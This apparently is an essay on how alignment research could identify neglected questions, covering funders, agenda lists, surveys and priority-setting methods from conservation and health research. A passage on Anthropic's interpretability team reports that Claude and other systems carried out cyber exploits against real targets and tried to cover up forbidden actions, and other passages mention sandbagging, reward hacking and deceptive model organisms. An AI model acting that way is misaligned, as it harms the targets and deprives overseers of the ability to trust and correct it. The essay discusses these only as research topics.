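# How the alignment field could find neglected research questions

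## What counts as a neglected research question

Alignment is the field of research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and behave safely when they pursue something else. Some researchers work on training methods, such as how to use people's judgments of model answers they cannot fully check. Others build tools for reading the inner workings of neural networks, or test whether a model will deceive the people who oversee it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that the hardest version of the problem, aligning systems far more capable than any human, remains unsolved.

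The questions these researchers choose matter because developers rely on the answers. To show that a system is safe, a developer assembles a safety case, an argument built from research results, and a risk that nobody studied won't appear in it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that if AI agents take over alignment research, safety cases could become badly misleading even when no agent is trying to sabotage the work. One reason is that a much larger body of results can contain correlations that are hard to spot. If that is right, the volume of research is a poor guide to safety, and a field with many papers can still have missed a crucial question. Alignment researchers now find their questions largely through informal discussion and agenda posts (documents in which one author, group or funder sets out problems for others). Other fields also run priority-setting exercises,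 which are structured procedures for collecting and ranking research questions.

A research question is neglected if it gets little effort relative to how much its answer would matter. A question with two hundred people working on it may therefore be neglected, while one with two people may not be if its answer matters little. Some researchers use surveys to measure both relevance and effort and look for a relevance–effort gap, meaning above-average relevance with below-average effort.

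A count of papers covers only the effort half, and it does not explain itself. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven approaches. Two approaches had no papers: control, meaning techniques that keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, and multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting. Control was simply new. Delaney and colleagues knew of a single paper anywhere that used the framing, and they saw no particular reason for companies to stay away if outsiders showed that it worked. For multi-agent safety they identified an obstacle that might last: when several developers' systems jointly cause an accident, nobody knows whom to blame, so no one developer has much reason to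 prevent it. (The zero also overstated the gap, since DeepMind had done relevant work that their search missed.)

### Why a question gets no work

Some questions are neglected because nobody has thought of them. Nobody can give a current example of one, so the closest example is a question that someone has only just managed to state. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three aims that people tend to lump together as "alignment": doing tasks reliably, behaving with social judgment, and not taking over. Separating them raises questions about the trade-offs between them. For example, greater situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in) may prevent some incompetent mistakes, but does it also make the model better at sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on safety tests)? The paper's claim that nobody could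 state such questions without distinctions of this kind seems too strong, since a tester worried about sandbagging might arrive at the same question without them.

A clearer example from biology is DICER1, a gene needed for making microRNAs, which are small molecules that regulate other genes. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) write in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* that the gene's discovery came as an enormous surprise, because biologists had long paid little attention to gene regulation that does not work through proteins. Literature searches are of little use for finding questions like these because there is no heading to search under. More promising sources are horizon scans (structured searches for emerging issues that few people know about), contributors from neighbouring fields, and conceptual work that separates the different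 meanings of a muddled term.

Other questions are well known, but the people who would like to answer them lack the skills, the access or the money. For example, many businesses build products on AI companies' models through a programming interface, which may lack the safeguards in the companies' own apps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found little or no published work on how many of these businesses add their own safeguards, or how well they do it. The AI companies hold the usage logs and incident reports that would help. Strauss and colleagues also classified safety and reliability research from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. The causes probably differ, since companies have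 the data but also commercial reasons to keep quiet, while academics may want to do this research but lack the data.

In genetics, the missing resource is often a laboratory tool. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, tested 45 factors that might explain which genes authors highlight in a paper's title or abstract. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a public catalogue stocked a plasmid (a ring of DNA) for working with the gene. Cause may run both ways, since laboratories make such tools for the genes they already study. Questions blocked by missing tools or data are the easiest to collect. An organiser can ask the people who have run into the obstacle, then check the gap against an evidence map, which is a table of published studies sorted by question. Obtaining the data or the money afterwards is the difficult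 part.

Other questions are neglected because researchers have looked at them and judged them intractable or unimportant, perhaps rightly. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, try to define notions such as agency and optimisation in exact mathematical terms, in the hope of designing AI on firmer principles. Delaney and colleagues report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of the main proponents of this work, moved away from it because the institute had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Ageing is a similar case outside AI. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* attributes almost two thirds of global ill health to it in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Since these questions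 are already known, the task is to reconsider the judgments against them. A scoring exercise can help if raters score importance and tractability separately and write down their reasons. Researchers can then drop a judgment that was based on a missing tool or a deadline once the tool exists or the deadline changes.

Finally, incentives can steer people away from questions they know about, could study and think worthwhile. Multi-agent safety is one example in alignment, and research on "model organisms" is a clearer one. Researchers build these simple AI systems to show a fault such as deception, so that they can test remedies. Delaney and colleagues found one such paper among the 80 and suggested that companies may neglect this work because a court may more readily find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew how its product could be unsafe. Anthropic researchers pioneered the work anyway,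 so the incentive is not decisive. Academic rewards also leave gaps. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists weak incentives for negative results and adversarial critique among the habits of mainstream AI research that alignment would have to reverse.

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from outside AI. American alcohol researchers told interviewers that they would like to run trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, but held back because a politically powerful part of the public treats any goal except abstinence as taboo. The case suggests that an open call for neglected questions may fail when the people who know a question best have reasons not to raise it under their own names. Anonymous submission should help, and so should asking people who don't have those reasons.

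### Undone science

Sociologists call much of the research that incentives leave out "undone science". The term refers to research that social movements or other civil society groups identify as potentially of broad benefit, but that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored. Frickel and colleagues trace it to who sets the agenda. Because research is expensive and elites decide what public and private funders pay for, the knowledge produced tends to rest on the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They call this only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree, and some research costs little.

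One of their cases concerns people living beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana and California, who suspected that emissions were making them ill. Official monitoring typically averaged air samples over 24 hours every sixth day, which hides short bursts of pollution. From the mid-1990s, residents used a cheap sampler called the "bucket" to collect air for a few minutes when it seemed worst. Laboratories analysed the samples with a federally recognised method, so experts could not dismiss the readings as artefacts of the device. They objected instead that Louisiana's legal limits apply to averages over eight hours or a year. Shell Chemical started its own monitoring programme in the town of Norco in 2002, after residents had documented very high concentrations there, but that programme also focused on long-term averages, so the residents' question about short peaks stayed open.

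Whether something counts as a research gap also depends on who is judging. Frickel and colleagues borrow three terms from the sociologist Matthias Gross. Nonknowledge is a known unknown that seems worth pursuing, negative knowledge is knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth having, and nescience is when nobody knows that there is anything to know. The movement that wants a piece of undone science sees it as nonknowledge, but the researchers who would have to produce it may see it as negative knowledge. An organiser who invites only established researchers may therefore hear them call a question worthless when they merely find it unwelcome.

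Inviting outsiders to help set research priorities does not guarantee that neglected questions will get attention. In a British breast cancer charity, most of the women interviewed did not want to influence its research priorities, and several thought it improper to try. Environmental causes of the disease remained a concern of a marginal group within the wider movement.

Calling for missing research can also be a mistake. In a dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes, critics argued that regulators could never test the tens of thousands of such substances one by one, and that every call for more single-chemical studies propped up a system that was bound to fail. They wanted regulators to treat the substances as a class and industry to develop alternatives. A long-unanswered question on a priority list may likewise need to be reworded before anyone funds work on it.

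### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual rule for deciding where an extra researcher would do the most good multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, defines importance as the good done by solving the problem, tractability as the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve, and neglectedness as how few resources the problem has now. The units cancel, so the product is the good done per extra person or dollar. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the rule around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a charity research project that later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014.

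Suppose there are two research areas, with invented numbers:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done if solved | 100 units | 30 units |
| Share solved by doubling the workforce | 10% | 10% |
| Researchers now | 100 | 5 |
| Good done by one more researcher | 100 × 0.10 × 1/100 = 0.10 | 30 × 0.10 × 1/5 = 0.60 |

Area B is less than a third as important as area A, but one more person does six times as much good there, because adding one person takes B a fifth of the way to doubling and A only a hundredth. The advantage shrinks as B gains researchers, and the two areas tie when B has 30. This calculation assumes logarithmic returns, where each doubling of researchers produces the same amount of progress, which 80,000 Hours thinks is the most likely pattern. (Exact logarithms give 0.14 for A and 0.79 for B instead of 0.10 and 0.60.) The assumption fits badly where a project yields almost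 nothing until its last piece is in place, as a proof or a complete safety argument might.

80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Research questions are very narrow problems, so almost any of them looks neglected if it is worded specifically enough. 80,000 Hours also warns that effort can be indirect. Most progress against ageing, for example, has probably come from general biomedical research that wasn't aimed at it.

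The serious objection is that low effort may reflect good judgment. Suppose Area B has five researchers because everyone else looked and saw that doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem, not 10%. One more person there is then worth 0.06, and Area A is the better choice. *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 forum essay by a writer called Arepo, treats a low headcount as much weaker evidence than even a shallow look at the problem itself. 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only where others have bad reasons for it, but replies that such reasons are common because society is far from efficient at directing effort towards good ends. It adds that the first work on a problem no one is working on also gives information about whether it is solvable.

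Genetics offers a way to test that reply, because genome-wide experiments measure a gene's importance independently of how many papers discuss it. The most-studied genes are three to five times as likely as others to show signs of medical or biological importance, so researchers' attention partly follows importance. But Stoeger and colleagues could predict a gene's funding from the US National Institutes of Health, with a rank correlation of 0.70, from its physical and biological traits and the research history of related genes in other species. Adding 3,176 features on known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73. Scientists who avoid obscure genes also don't seem to be protecting their impact, because Richardson and colleagues found that papers on less-studied genes have tended to collect more citations since 2001. Citations are a loose proxy for value, and perhaps only striking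 results on obscure genes get published, but the genetic evidence still favours the reply.

It carries over to alignment only in part, because the field has no independent measure of which questions matter. If few people work on an alignment question, that is a reason to ask why. The shallow look that Arepo recommends usually takes little effort, so researchers can do it before committing a year to the question.

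### Generating, ranking and getting questions studied

People who call for a better method of finding neglected questions may want new questions, a ranking of existing questions, or research on the top-ranked ones. *Ideometrics* (Rudan and Sheikh, 2025) collects more than 70 methods from many disciplines and sorts them into generating, evaluating and prioritising ideas. Several methods fall into all three categories, including the Delphi method (repeated rounds of anonymous expert ratings, with the group's results shown between rounds) and the CHNRI method, a scoring procedure for health research that Rudan devised. Evaluating and prioritising are both part of ranking, and there is no separate category for getting a question studied.

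Genetics research shows how many candidate questions can be lost at that point. Richardson and colleagues examined 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. The studies found 18,295 genes whose activity changed, each a possible research question. Their titles and abstracts named 161 of these genes, mostly ones that were already well known, and 1,678 later papers citing the studies named only 692. A better way of generating candidates would have changed little in this case.

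Each job also has its own test of success. Generating questions succeeds if the list contains questions the field did not already have. Ranking them succeeds if those near the top turn out to matter more than those near the bottom, which may take years to learn. Getting them studied succeeds if the list has follow-up impact, meaning research, funding or policy that would not have happened without it.

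## How alignment researchers choose their questions now

No organisation collects and ranks questions for alignment as a whole. One-off attempts to do so include the Singapore Consensus, a set of priorities that came out of a 2025 conference, and a 2025 expert survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Researchers usually get their questions from published lists, online forums, mentors, funders and employers.

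| Route | Who proposes questions | Who filters them | How a newcomer meets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda posts and problem lists | Established researchers | The authors themselves | Reads the list, often on a colleague's advice |
| Forum discussion | Anyone with an account | Readers, through votes and comments | Browses popular posts |
| Training programmes | Mentors, sometimes applicants | Mentors | Applies to work with a mentor |
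| Funders' calls | The funder's staff and advisers | Staff and outside reviewers | Reads the call when looking for money |
| Laboratories' priorities | Research teams | Team leaders | Reads the team's papers and job adverts |

### Agenda posts and problem lists

The best-known early list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. They chose five problems that machine-learning researchers could start on with the systems that existed then. One was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system on tasks that are impractical for people to check every time. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, covered a wider range of subjects, including the use of machine learning for cyberdefence. *Foundational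 Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Usman Anwar and colleagues, is much longer and lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions.

Nobody seems to have checked what researchers later did about each question on any of these lists. Citation counts are a poor substitute, because authors often cite such a list just to show that their topic matters. Reward hacking and scalable oversight both appear in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), about nine years after Amodei and colleagues picked them, so both have held people's interest. They might have done so without the list, because engineers were going to run into both problems once companies began training models on human ratings.

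A more recent list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), has more than two dozen authors from companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from nonprofits, and from universities such as MIT and Harvard. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Although the authors have a wide range of employers, they work in a narrow range of specialities. Such a group knows far better than an outsider which interpretability questions are still open, but it is badly placed to judge whether interpretability as a whole should have more people or fewer.

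### Forums and conversation

Much of the field's public discussion takes place on LessWrong and its more selective sister site, the Alignment Forum. Anyone can propose questions on LessWrong, and readers filter them by voting and commenting. In a yearly review, the site's users also choose the fifty or so older posts that have held up best. This gives a question that got little attention at first a second chance, if someone remembers it.

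Other questions never reach a forum. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, notes that many ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. A newcomer in another city has no access to those. Common themes in the experts' answers about the field's mistakes included insularity and too little independent thought. But the answers varied a lot, and the interviewer chose people partly because they were easy to track down.

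### Mentors in training programmes

Many newcomers get their first alignment question from a mentor. Applicants to MATS, one of the larger training programmes, ask to work with particular researchers, who decide whom to take and usually shape the project. A good mentor can steer a beginner away from dead ends that nobody has written up. But mentors bring newcomers into their own topics, and some of those newcomers later mentor others in the same topics, so a topic that starts without a mentor may get no new researchers.

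Applicants' own interests also affect which questions get studied. In MATS's figures on 719 people who applied to two of its rounds in 2024 and 2025, interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most towards men and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. Cooperative AI, which concerns how AI systems and people can work together, also drew relatively more women. A programme that advertised in different places would probably have people working on different questions.

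### Funders' calls

Funders now have more influence over the choice of questions than they did two years ago because they spend much more. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

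In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas. Staff drew up the list of areas with their technical advisers. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks, and staff explicitly invited people who had barely thought about the topics. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas the grant evaluators already knew, and that they did not intend it as a list of the most important ones.

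Staff marked eight favourite areas with a star and three others with a dagger to indicate a high bar for proposals. The daggered areas were more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The last two probably contain a good share of the neglected questions. Open Philanthropy thought it quite possible that no approach then under discussion would be enough for superintelligence, yet it advised applicants who had a choice to avoid the daggered areas. This may be because reviewers can judge a plan for a jailbreaking experiment much more easily than a plan to rethink the whole problem, and a lower bar might have brought in hundreds of weak proposals. Still, a newcomer who uses the call as a guide will conclude that familiar experimental work is safer. Within interpretability, however, staff encouraged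 less familiar work by asking for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which were then the most widely studied tool for finding the concepts a network represents.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a more formal selection process for its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025. The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants worked with staff on their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty won funding. None of the five criteria measures how much work a question is already getting, although innovation comes close. The winners included people from mathematics, learning theory and economics, so the process was open to other fields. The UK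 government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad goals for the Alignment Project: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and designing systems that don't try. But the more detailed agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, acknowledges that many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers better. This emphasis is unsurprising, since Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, was the institute's chief scientist at the time. The agenda welcomes proposals on other problems and suggests looking for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and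 Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. This advice is useful for a newcomer, but it doesn't help anyone find a question missing from all those lists.

Researchers can also turn to smaller funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Manifund, a platform where individual "regrantors" decide independently what to fund and can send money within days, so a researcher with an unusual question needs to convince only one of them. Companies also give support in kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, and deliberately leaves its list of research directions incomplete. The credits still favour questions that someone can study by training an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify.

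All these calls depend on somebody applying. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a forum post from Coefficient Giving, suggests that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in the wild and a more robust system for reporting incidents. The funder's remedy is "active grantmaking", in which staff sketch a missing project, look for someone to lead it and persuade that person to take the money. This takes far more staff time than judging applications. In September 2026 the funder launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders to take on problems that "no one owns", with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. The staff evidently already have a list of gaps but not enough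 people to fill them.

### Laboratories' internal priorities

AI companies employ many of the field's researchers, and a company team can change direction without asking anyone outside. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models had become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only the written text may miss trouble. Another was a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after the fact, since Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real targets and tried to cover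 up forbidden actions.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described the team's pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of a good outcome from advanced AI. The team chooses among those problems by comparative advantage, meaning what it can do better than others could. Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey had both signed the January 2025 list of open problems in interpretability, so a list of this kind can lag behind its signatories' priorities within a year or two.

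Both teams may well be right to move to shorter-term work. But they are two of the leading groups in their subject, so the longer-term work they leave behind becomes more neglected, and a count of papers from 2024 or 2025 will not show this yet. Newcomers mostly see the outcome of such decisions, on team pages like Anthropic's *Alignment* or in job adverts, and seldom see which questions the team considered and dropped.

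### What alignment researchers think of the field's choices

In 2024 AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the effective altruism community who did not work on alignment. It recruited almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents answered personality and moral-values questionnaires, then rated statements about the field on a five-point scale. They rated most statements twice, once for their own view and once for what they thought the community believed.

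The researchers considered evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) and interpretability the most promising directions. Practical work on current models, such as removing deception, came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment. Theoretical work, including provably safe designs and corrigibility (the property of accepting correction), came last. The interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* were also most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research, so the ranking probably reflects opinion at the time.

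Yet the respondents generally thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, and that it did not cover the plausible approaches well. More than 55% wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary. In written answers they named neuroscience, cognitive psychology, game theory and philosophy, among others, but they gave AE Studio few practical proposals for bringing those fields in.

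The paired ratings are perhaps the most useful part for anyone planning a priority-setting exercise. Respondents accurately predicted how the community ranked research directions, but they misjudged several of its other views. They expected colleagues to see progress in AI capabilities and progress in alignment as incompatible, when most did not, and to be more pessimistic about alignment than those colleagues actually were. Respondents had evidently learned from informal discussion which topics were popular, but had formed a distorted picture of the beliefs behind that popularity.

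A commenter who had abandoned the survey partway through guessed that its sample leaned towards junior, less involved people who valued their time less. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. It also listed respondents' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. These details show that most respondents were not hobbyists, but not that they were typical, because a single respondent was enough to put an employer on the list and no response rate can be calculated for an open invitation. The survey also took its research directions from an existing catalogue, so respondents could not rate approaches missing from it.

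AE Studio had a stake in the result too, because it had already committed to neglected approaches. It suspected that researchers liked evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious, and that the field had settled on a local optimum, better than similar options but not the best available. The ratings can't test this suspicion, since the same ranking would appear if those directions were the best.

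### AE Studio's "neglected approaches" programme

AE Studio had set out its own plan in December 2023, in *The Neglected Approaches Approach*. The argument is that alignment is still a young field, that researchers have explored only a small part of it, and that somebody should therefore try many unpopular ideas at once. A footnote gives the arithmetic. If there are *n* neglected approaches and each independently has a probability *p* of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is

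1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1%, this comes to about 63% for 100 approaches and more than 99% for 1,000.

The formula is correct, but it supports the programme less than it appears to. AE Studio proposed ten ideas, and for ten the same formula gives just under 10%. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every neglected approach fails for a shared reason, such as advanced AI arriving before any of them is ready, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance of being crucial. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success among 100 falls to 43%, and adding more approaches can't raise it above 50%. Three of the ten ideas relied on brain–computer interfaces, so they could easily share a reason for failure. A crucial approach also helps only if someone works on it long enough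 to recognise that it is crucial.

The other ideas included studying how the brain produces empathy and altruism to build the same tendencies into AI, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. AE Studio also invited outsiders to submit ideas, with small prizes for the best after expert review. One commenter objected that its criteria left out the possibility of doing harm, and thought that training AI on signals from people's brains would encourage the system to manipulate those signals. AE Studio replied that it took such risks seriously and that its own contribution to dangerous capabilities would be small compared with everyone else's.

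The same commenter proposed a neglected idea of his own, a language model built to keep separate track of each person in a conversation. A member of the project doubted that it could compete with leading models and said that some approaches are "neglected for a good reason". That may have been a fair technical judgment. Even a programme for neglected ideas has to filter proposals, and in this case the filter was one researcher's opinion, though the commenter could at least read it and reply.

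Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in an outside catalogue of alignment work, estimates that the programme has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff and lists three papers. One is about making AI agents more honest by increasing "self-other overlap", which means making a model represent itself and others more similarly. It grew out of the idea about empathy and altruism. Another is about a regularity in how language models process text, and the third reports that models describe subjective experience when prompted to attend to their own processing. None of the three is about brain–computer interfaces. By late 2026 AE Studio was also meeting officials in Congress and the White House, and a US defence procurement marketplace had rated one of its techniques "awardable", which makes it eligible for a contract. So the programme has produced work on unpopular topics,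 and at least one of the original ten ideas led to a paper. It is too early to say whether any of this work will prove crucial, but AE Studio itself put the chance at 1% per idea, so most of it probably won't.

### The case against informal choice

Critics of choosing questions informally argue that researchers gravitate to work that is easy, visible or likely to lead to a job. Statements from funders and laboratories support the claim about ease. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for conceptual work and new approaches, Anthropic's team wants results within 18 months, and Google DeepMind's team measures its progress by experimental feedback. Each choice is defensible, but together they make several funders and employers less likely to support a question that has no quick experiment.

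The routes also overlap, so one group's judgment can count several times. Anthropic helps fund the Alignment Project, publishes one of the lists the project recommends, employs people who wrote the interpretability problem list, and hires researchers. A newcomer who hears about the same topic from a list, a funder and an employer may mistake this for three independent opinions. Visibility also depends on overlapping social circles, as the lunchtime conversations suggest.

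There is less evidence about how jobs affect these choices. Young researchers presumably consider which topics have mentors, grants and vacancies, but neither the survey nor the interviews measured how much this affects what they choose. Crowding also doesn't prove that researchers are choosing badly, since a popular topic can still need more people.

### The case for informal choice

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve an initial $10 million for the institute he founded to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The Alignment Project, which selects grants using a shortlist, reviewers and a board, opened in summer 2025 and announced its first 60 grants the following February. If important problems appear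 with each new generation of models, several months is a serious delay. But the faster route depends on getting a first conversation with the funder, which is easier for a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, than for most people.

Informal discussion also carries tacit knowledge, which researchers would find hard to write down. Someone who has spent a year on a failed method knows which variations are worth another try and can tell a colleague in five minutes, but a scoring form captures little of this. Some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that people in the field already spend too much time on how their research is supposed to have an impact. On that view, a priority-setting exercise would make the problem worse by taking researchers away from the experiments that show whether an idea works.

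Finally, determined researchers can pursue an idea that a committee would reject. AE Studio could do this because its consulting business was profitable. A more important example is AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered. It was one of the two approaches missing from the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted up to July 2024. By early 2025, control evaluations were among Open Philanthropy's starred topics, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. A small group had turned an almost unstudied question into a funding priority within about a year, without a formal ranking exercise. It is much harder to know how often this happens, because ideas that fail to persuade a funder or employer usually leave no record.

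## Collecting candidate questions from many people

One way to record unpopular ideas is to ask hundreds of people for questions and write down every one before anyone judges it. Conservation scientists do this in "100 questions" exercises. In British health research, patients, carers and clinicians do it in James Lind Alliance partnerships, which end with an agreed top ten of unanswered questions.

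### The "100 questions" exercise

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, organised the first of these exercises in 2005 to find the ecological questions that British policymakers most wanted answered. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes a later one, published in 2009, that covered conservation worldwide. Its 44 participants came from international conservation groups (21), universities (14) and government or intergovernmental bodies (nine). They canvassed their professional networks through emails, workshops and conversations, and 761 people contributed 2,291 questions. Conservationists with no direct or indirect connection to the 44 had little chance of contributing.

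| Stage | Who decided | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 761 contributors | 2,291 |
| Vote before the workshop | Participants separately, often with colleagues' help | 1,655 |
| First day | Specialist groups for each of 15 themes | 258 |
| Second day, in groups | Three groups, each choosing 30 questions and 10 reserves | 90, plus 30 reserves |
| Second day, full meeting | Everyone, by majority vote | 82, plus 30 reserves |
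| Final vote | Everyone, choosing 10 of the reserves | 100 |

Before the workshop, the organiser asked participants to keep about 5% of the questions in the themes they knew. Yet 72% of the questions survived, because each needed only one vote and many participants kept more than 100. This low threshold helps unusual questions, which may have only one supporter. But it left the specialist groups with about 110 questions per theme, and they removed 84% of them in a day. Sutherland and colleagues think workshop time is better spent discussing a smaller set of good questions.

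The organisers of these exercises also set rules for wording. Each question should:

- be answerable with a realistic research design
- have a factual answer that doesn't depend on value judgments
- address an important gap in knowledge
- be small enough for one research team
- be more specific than a general topic
- have a better answer than "it all depends"
- need more than a yes or no, unless it tests a precise statement
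- name a subject, an intervention and a measurable outcome, if it is about the effect of an intervention.

In alignment, "Is debate a good way to oversee AI?" breaks several of these rules. A better version might be "How much more accurately do non-experts judge a model's answers to physics problems after two copies of the model have argued about them?" A research team could start designing an experiment to answer that question straight away.

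The rules would also exclude some questions that alignment researchers care about. Nobody has a standard research design for working out what makes a system an agent, and the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow when people disagree is partly about values. Organisers can treat the rules as aspirations, as they did at the workshop for a similar American exercise. Even the global list has exceptions. One of the two sample questions in the British Ecological Society's *100 Questions to Conserve Global Biodiversity* is whether there are critical thresholds of biodiversity loss, which someone could answer with a yes.

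The voting changed more than anything else as the organisers gained experience. In the first British exercise, policymakers stuck gold stars (two points) and silver stars (one point) on posters of questions while others watched. Academics helped with the wording and pointed out questions that research had already answered, but could not vote. In later exercises both groups voted, and in some, participants voted separately in the first round before they met. Sutherland and colleagues consider this more rigorous, though they still sometimes used a show of hands at workshops because it took 30 seconds, whereas collating scores took tens of minutes.

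In Future Earth's *Any questions?* (2014), Sutherland recalls that academics and policymakers often rejected each other's questions. Academics typically objected that something was not a research question, and policymakers that it was not interesting or useful. His solution is to look for questions that are both researchable and useful. That makes sense for an exercise meant to inform policy, but it excludes any question that only one side accepts. An organiser looking for neglected questions should keep a separate list of those.

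### The James Lind Alliance partnership

The James Lind Alliance is a non-profit initiative that started in 2004, partly because researchers were studying different treatments from the ones that patients and clinicians wanted to know about. More than 150 partnerships have published a top ten, according to Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*. The early ones considered only treatments, but later ones have also covered causes, diagnosis and care. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, divide the procedure into eight steps:

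1. **Steering group.** Patients, carers and clinicians, with equal representation, agree the scope and oversee the work. An adviser from the Alliance chairs the group.
2. **Open survey.** The group invites questions, usually for two or three months, and may add gaps that published reviews and guidelines mention.
3. **Longlist.** An information specialist removes submissions that are out of scope and merges similar ones, leaving 40 to 70 questions.
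4. **Shortlist.** The team checks that research has not already answered the questions, and a second survey cuts them to 20 to 30.
5. **Workshop.** Patients, carers and clinicians agree a top ten.
6. **Publication.** The partnership publishes both the shortlist and the top ten.
7. **Follow-up.** Members try to persuade funders and researchers to take up the questions.
8. **Monitoring.** They track what happens to the list.

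At the workshop, small mixed groups discuss and rank the shortlist. Facilitators combine the groups' rankings, and the next round starts from the combined order. After up to three rounds, with people changing groups at least once, everyone meets to settle the final ten. The facilitators try to stop confident speakers, often clinicians, from dominating.

The survey in the second step is unusual because it does not ask for research questions. The James Lind Alliance (2021) guidebook advises partnerships to ask people to write about what matters to them, so that those who know nothing about research can take part. Partnerships should ask clinicians more specifically to recall moments with a patient when they did not know what to do and wished they did. The guidebook distinguishes this from recalling an area where research is lacking, which would probably produce topics that clinicians had read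 about. It also tells organisers to assure clinicians that nobody will link their names to an admission of doubt.

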